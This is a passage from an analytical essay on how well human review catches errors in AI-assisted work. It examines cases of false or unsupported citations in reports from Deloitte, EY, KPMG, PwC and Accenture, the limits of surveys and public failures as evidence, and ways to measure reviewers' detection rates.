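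His alternative is institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. A business has no equivalent of that public review, but it can still require the justification and the evidence. For example, before launching a drafting tool, it could plant 200 errors in a trial queue and refuse to count review as a safeguard if its staff caught only 40 of them. Approval in advance can't correct an individual letter that turns out to be wrong, so a customer who receives one still needs to reach somebody with the authority to correct it.

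## What has happened in organisations that rely on review

Since August 2025, outsiders have found false or misleading citations in reports from all of the Big Four accounting firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Each firm has responded by correcting or withdrawing at least one report. These firms sell advice on AI and check other companies' accounts, so the cases show that review can fail even in an organisation with expert staff and written policies, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it fails.

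Deloitte wrote its reports for paying clients. The other three firms published theirs to promote their expertise, so they may have checked them less carefully.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August, a journalist emailed the department a list of errors a welfare academic had found in the report. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released that email and the letters it exchanged with Deloitte.

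According to the email, the report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. One of them was cited on five different pages. An article by Carolyn Adams also seemed not to exist. A fourth reference, to an article by Terry Carney, had the right author and journal issue but the wrong title. Deloitte cited it to justify principles for modular software, but in it Carney argued against excessive conditions on welfare. A reviewer could have caught the two books by looking them up, but would have had to read Carney's article to see that it didn't support the claim. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

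Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. With the client's agreement, its team had used a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte described both tasks as related to publishing. For the citations, staff gave the AI the full list of sources.

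Asking a language model to complete citations while formatting them invites it to make up whatever is missing. The errors may have got through because formatting sounds harmless. The timing was also risky, because anyone who had approved the citations before they were formatted had approved a different text. Ordinary software could have compared the finished citations with the source list and flagged every title that wasn't on it.

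#### Two accounts of the review

In the September letter, Deloitte wrote that the whole team had been trained on generative AI, including on the importance of checking its output against source materials. It said staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, the chief executive of Deloitte Australia gave the department a different account, acknowledging in a letter of apology that the firm had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025).

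Both accounts could be true if someone read the output without comparing it with the sources. The remedy depends on whether reviewers did the required check. If they did and still missed the errors, the firm needs a better check. If they skipped it, the firm needs to make sure it happens, for example by asking reviewers to record where they found each source.

A long reference list is hard to clean up completely. Suppose an AI tool puts 20 false references into a list of 100, and a reviewer who reads through the list has a 90% chance of spotting each one. The chance of spotting all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Discovering that the list is unreliable is easier. A reviewer who looks up ten references at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one false one, and can then insist that someone check the rest.

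#### What Deloitte admitted and changed

Deloitte accepted that AI tools had caused the citation errors, but the department said Deloitte had been slow to do so. On 8 September Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised at once for what they called poorly transcribed citations, but did not tell the department that AI was the cause. Deloitte had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on disclosing AI use to clients. Rishniw demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. If looking up a reference takes an employee ten minutes at A$200 an hour, that sum would pay for about 2,900 checks.

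Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed an independent review of the whole report. According to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, the department confirmed that staff did the review by hand. The new version removed more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes and corrected the summary of the court case. Deloitte maintains that none of this affects its findings. That is plausible for a project about computer code, although at least one design principle, which cited Carney's article, lost its stated support.

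Deloitte may lose more in government work than it paid back in the refund. In December 2025, officials told senators that the government was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

Deloitte Canada had a similar problem with a report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which cost nearly C$1.6 million. According to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*, an emeritus professor listed as a co-author of one cited article said the article was entirely fabricated. The province began a review of how AI is used in government procurement. AB Magazine reported that Deloitte acknowledged the errors and submitted an amended report.

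### EY, KPMG and PwC

The main accuser in the other three cases is GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking citations. It scans large consultancies' public reports automatically, and its staff then check the results by hand. GPTZero profits from alarm about false citations, so its interpretations deserve some suspicion, but many of its findings are easy to verify because anyone with a copy of the report can look for the cited source.

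#### EY Canada's report on loyalty fraud

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes, which EY Canada published in late 2025 under the names of two partners and a senior manager. GPTZero classed 16 of the report's 27 citations as invented, according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*.

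That count includes some weak evidence. GPTZero labelled several sources "hallucinated" partly because their links were dead, although in one case it acknowledged that the publisher might have removed the page. The report's contradictions are stronger evidence. Its summary valued the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and said that people leave 30–50% of them unused. Page 10 gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion. The report also credited the same statistic about theft to one company on page 6 and to another on page 11.

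A reviewer who remembered the earlier pages well could have caught these contradictions without an outside source. The contradictions are therefore better evidence of poor review than GPTZero's estimate that AI wrote 72% of the text, because a company can use AI to write text and still review it properly.

One invented source in the report, a McKinsey study, would have been difficult to catch. GPTZero found the same citation in a blog post from six months earlier, so a reviewer who searched for the title might have taken the blog as confirmation. It is safer to look for the study on McKinsey's own website.

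EY removed the report and told the *Financial Times* that it was "reviewing the circumstances that led to this article's publication". It also said the study wasn't connected to work for any client. By then, an article that mentioned the report had appeared in more than 60 Australian newspapers.

#### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025 KPMG published a report describing how companies around the world were using AI agents to serve their customers. According to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* in June 2026 that the report's descriptions of their AI use were wrong. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation.

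These denials are the strongest evidence in the case, because the four organisations know what software they use and don't sell citation checkers. KPMG could have learned this before release by sending each organisation the paragraph about it. This check would have worked whether the mistake came from an AI system, a careless employee or an unreliable website.

GPTZero found that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 had a wrong title, author or date but seemed to match a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace. For the 33 citations it could match, GPTZero also judged whether the source supported the claim. The table below combines the two sets of verdicts.

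| Citation | Source supports the claim | Supports it partly | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong title, author or date (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

A reviewer who checked only whether each citation was accurate would have passed two claims that their sources don't support, and objected to 11 that were fine. Five accurate citations are too few to compare the two rows reliably. GPTZero made all of these judgements itself, and three of the five citations it counted as accurate had a wrong author or year. Still, many of the misleading claims would have been misleading even if every reference had been correct. For example, the report cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway uses AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI. Another source, about a Dutch telecoms company, used "agents" to mean human employees.

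GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the citations or claims before publication. But four of the five accurate citations came from a run of nine in a different format. GPTZero thinks a person may have edited these nine or a better tool may have produced them, so somebody may have checked part of the list. The extent of AI involvement is also unconfirmed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026). KPMG referred to its rules on human oversight in a statement reported in the Executive Brief's *Only 5 of KPMG’s 45 citations check out, GPTZero says*, but having such rules doesn't show that anyone followed them for this report.

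#### PwC's Middle East reports

In July 2026, GPTZero criticised four reports that PwC Middle East had published between 2024 and 2026. One of them promotes a PwC method called Citizen Pulse for collecting feedback from the public. The report names Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia as users, but none of the pages it cites as evidence mentions the method. GPTZero concluded that PwC seemed to have made up both the method and its users. The conclusion about the method goes too far, because GPTZero itself found some evidence that PwC ran surveys under that name in Australia between 2018 and 2023.

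Another report put the number of public charging points for electric vehicles in China at 13 million. GPTZero found 3.58 million in the cited source, and suggests that the higher figure is the number of electric cars sold. The figure looked plausible and the source was real and relevant, so a reviewer would have had to open the source to notice the mistake.

*PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) described the reports as "stuffed with fake footnotes and made-up sources". Yet only four citations across the four reports met GPTZero's definition of an AI-invented citation. The more common fault was a real source that didn't support the claim. PwC Middle East told the *Financial Times* that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", according to International Accounting Bulletin. New citations may be enough for some of the claims, but if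 a government doesn't use Citizen Pulse, PwC has to remove the claim that it does.

The most telling evidence about PwC's review is two editing errors unrelated to AI. One report printed the same subtitle and paragraph on pages 4 and 10, and another skipped from reference 4 to reference 6. A careful final read would probably have caught both. The tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com" in a footnote's web address is weaker evidence. It suggests that someone got the link from ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the report or that nobody opened the page.

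### Whether AI caused the errors

Accenture accepts that one of its reports contained errors but denies that AI caused them. In November 2026, GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers: 15 of 89 in an agriculture report by Accenture and IE University, and 16 of 156 in two research papers by Accenture employees. Accenture said that its review of the agriculture report had found "human error" and no evidence of AI hallucinations, but declined to explain how it had reached that conclusion. It said it would correct and republish the report.

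The headline of Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) presents an allegation as fact and puts all 31 citations in one report. The article itself, however, explains that GPTZero's definition includes real publications cited with a wrong title, author or date, and that the 31 should not be described as proven inventions. It adds that two of the three papers were not official Accenture publications.

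Across these cases, what firms have acknowledged is often much less than what outsiders allege.

| Firm | What it has acknowledged | What outsiders allege beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia | AI tools caused false citations, and staff didn't follow the proper review process | The report used a real article to support something it didn't argue |
| EY Canada | It removed the report and is reviewing how it came to publish it | 16 of 27 citations were AI inventions |
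| KPMG | It withdrew the report and is investigating | AI produced many of the case studies, and nobody checked them |
| PwC Middle East | A limited number of citations need updating | AI invented customers for a PwC product |
| Accenture | Human error led to mistakes in one report | AI invented citations in three papers |

If an AI system makes up a source and a reviewer approves it, "AI error" and "human error" can both be accurate descriptions of the mistake. A firm that blames only its tool or only its reviewer may be hiding a problem with the other.

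The cause of these errors matters less to customers, who are misled either way, than to anyone using these cases to judge AI drafting. People also wrote inaccurate references before language models existed, and The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources* questions whether the PwC case is an AI problem. A fair test would apply the same checks to reports these firms published before 2022. If those had nearly as many unsupported claims, the firms' standards of review would be a bigger problem than their use of AI.

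GPTZero offers its citation checker as a remedy. The company says the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but that false alarms are more common than misses because it flags anything it can't verify online. Suppose a firm checks 10,000 references, of which 1% are invented, and the tool wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 99 invented references and 495 sound ones. A person could then examine 594 references instead of 10,000, but a firm that treated every flag as proof would delete five sound references for every invented one. Even a perfect citation checker would have missed most of the problems in the PwC reports.

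### What surveys add

Surveys can reach organisations whose failures never become public. One of the largest is Lockey and Gillespie's global survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who use AI, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said it had led them to make mistakes in their work. The researchers ran the survey with KPMG, which sells advice on governing AI and so benefits from a worrying result. This is a reason to look closely at what the figures measure, though it doesn't make them wrong.

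The 66% is a share of employees, so it can include both someone who skips one check in ten and someone who never checks anything. If each employee in that group failed to check 5% of their AI output, and everyone else checked all of theirs, about 3% of the total would go unchecked. If they failed to check half, 33% would. The figure also doesn't distinguish between emails to customers and output that nobody needs to verify, such as a list of ideas for a birthday lunch.

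The figure for mistakes has a different weakness, because people can report only the mistakes they know about. Someone who checks carefully will find more errors than someone who never looks, and so may report more. Some of those errors will have been caught before release, which means review worked. Asking whether errors had reached customers would be more relevant, but many of the answers would be guesses, so the share of managers who believe faulty AI work has reached their clients might not match the share of companies that have sent any.

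Small changes in wording can also produce large differences in figures. KPMG's withdrawn report put the share of chief executives who rank AI "as their top investment priority" at 55%. GPTZero found this suspicious because another KPMG publication from the same month gave a figure of 71%. The 71% was for chief executives who called AI "a top investment priority". Both figures may be right, since many people would agree that something is *a* top priority without agreeing that it is *the* top one.

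### Why public failures can't give an error rate

A failure becomes public only if a faulty draft gets past review and someone then notices the mistake and publicises it. Let f be the chance of this second step. With N drafts, an error rate of p and a detection rate of d, the number of known failures is:

known failures = N × p × (1 − d) × f

Two invented firms show why this number reveals so little about review.

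| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted reports drafted (N) | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of drafts with a serious error (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of faulty drafts caught (d) | 90% | 50% |
| Faulty reports released | 200 | 50 |
| Chance that a fault becomes public (f) | 2.5% | 10% |
| Known failures | 5 | 5 |

The press doesn't report on the invented citations that reviewers delete. Two firms could also have the same number of embarrassing headlines even if 1% of one firm's reports are faulty and 5% of the other's. None of the accounting firms has published figures that would show which of the two it resembles.

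The chance of exposure also depends on the type of work. Marketing reports are on the internet, where GPTZero can scan them, while most advice to clients stays private. An academic could find the errors in Deloitte's report because the government had made it public. Clients often struggle to notice such errors themselves. A commentator quoted in Accounting Times calls accounting a "credence good", meaning a service whose quality the buyer can't easily judge. Marketing material and false citations, which anyone can check, are therefore probably overrepresented among known failures compared with bad advice based on genuine sources.

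Recent work looks better than it is, because its faults take time to find. A journalist contacted Australia's employment department about Deloitte's report 49 days after the report's date. KPMG's report was public for about seven and a half months before GPTZero criticised it. If such delays are typical, many of the faulty reports firms released in the second half of 2026 have not yet been identified.

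Academic publishing has better data, because researchers can count all the references they examined as well as the false ones. As Tay describes, Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. That is 0.13% of all the references they checked, though the share for 2025 alone must be higher because the total includes earlier years. Even so, a report like KPMG's, where most of the citations were inaccurate, seems far from typical.

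The comparison is loose, since a wrong title is a less serious fault than an invented source, and many of the papers in the audit had not been peer reviewed. Expert review doesn't reliably catch invented references either. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reported that GPTZero found more than 100 of them in papers that a leading AI conference had accepted. Peer reviewers concentrate on whether the research is sound and seldom look up every reference, so this is better evidence that they leave references unchecked than that they check poorly.

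### Measuring review directly

An organisation can estimate its detection rate from its own records if it counts the faulty drafts that reviewers caught and then audits what it released:

d = faulty drafts caught / (faulty drafts caught + faulty drafts found after release)

If reviewers catch 70 faulty drafts and a thorough audit of the released work finds 30 more, the detection rate is about 70%, or lower if the audit misses some. Deloitte could probably calculate this rate for the individual errors in its Australian report if someone recorded what the first review corrected. Its letters to the government don't include the number of errors caught in that review or the number found later. One report would be weak evidence about Deloitte's other work, but audits of a dozen reports chosen at random would be much better evidence about its review than all the published cases together.

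Very few organisations have published how many errors their reviewers miss in AI drafts during ordinary work. The hospital in the mammography experiment by Evans and colleagues measured how many cancers its radiologists missed in ordinary work, but they were reading images, not AI drafts. Biro and colleagues measured how physicians handled AI-written replies, but in a simulation. Companies that use AI drafting are more likely to publish how much time it saves or how many drafts go out unchanged.

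One likely reason is commercial embarrassment, since a company that announced a 60% detection rate would be telling customers that it misses 40% of faulty drafts. Another is the amount of work involved. Suppose the hypothetical email company changes its review screen and wants to know whether the share of faulty emails after review has fallen from 1.6% to 0.8%. To have an 80% chance of confirming that fall, it would need to audit about 2,900 emails from before the change and 2,900 from after it, which would take nearly 1,000 hours at ten minutes each. Measuring detection with planted errors takes less work, provided they resemble the real ones.

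A consultancy releases too few reports to find out quickly whether a new review process reduces errors. If 10% of its reports contain a serious error and the new process halves that share, it would need to audit about 430 reports from before the change and 430 from after it to detect the improvement. A firm that publishes 100 reports a year would need more than eight years to produce that many, and the AI tools would have changed several times by then. It could learn faster by giving two groups of reviewers the same faulty drafts and having one group use the old process and the other the new one.

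Software companies can measure how well review works more easily than most organisations. Their systems normally record every change to the code and who approved it, so when a defect appears months later, engineers can often trace it to the change that caused it. The company can then compare how often AI-written and human-written changes needed a fix after approval. This comparison requires records of later defects as well as approvals, and the approval records that Yu, Liu and Zhang studied don't include the defects that reviewers let through.

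Even when a company counts defects, a simple comparison of AI-written and human-written code can mislead. If engineers give AI agents the easy jobs, AI-written code will seem safer than it is. Newer code also seems safer than older code because its defects have had less time to surface. The company should therefore compare changes of similar size and difficulty over the same period after release. Requiring a senior engineer to approve every AI-written change gives senior engineers more work, and the company needs this comparison to tell whether the rule prevents many defects or hardly any.
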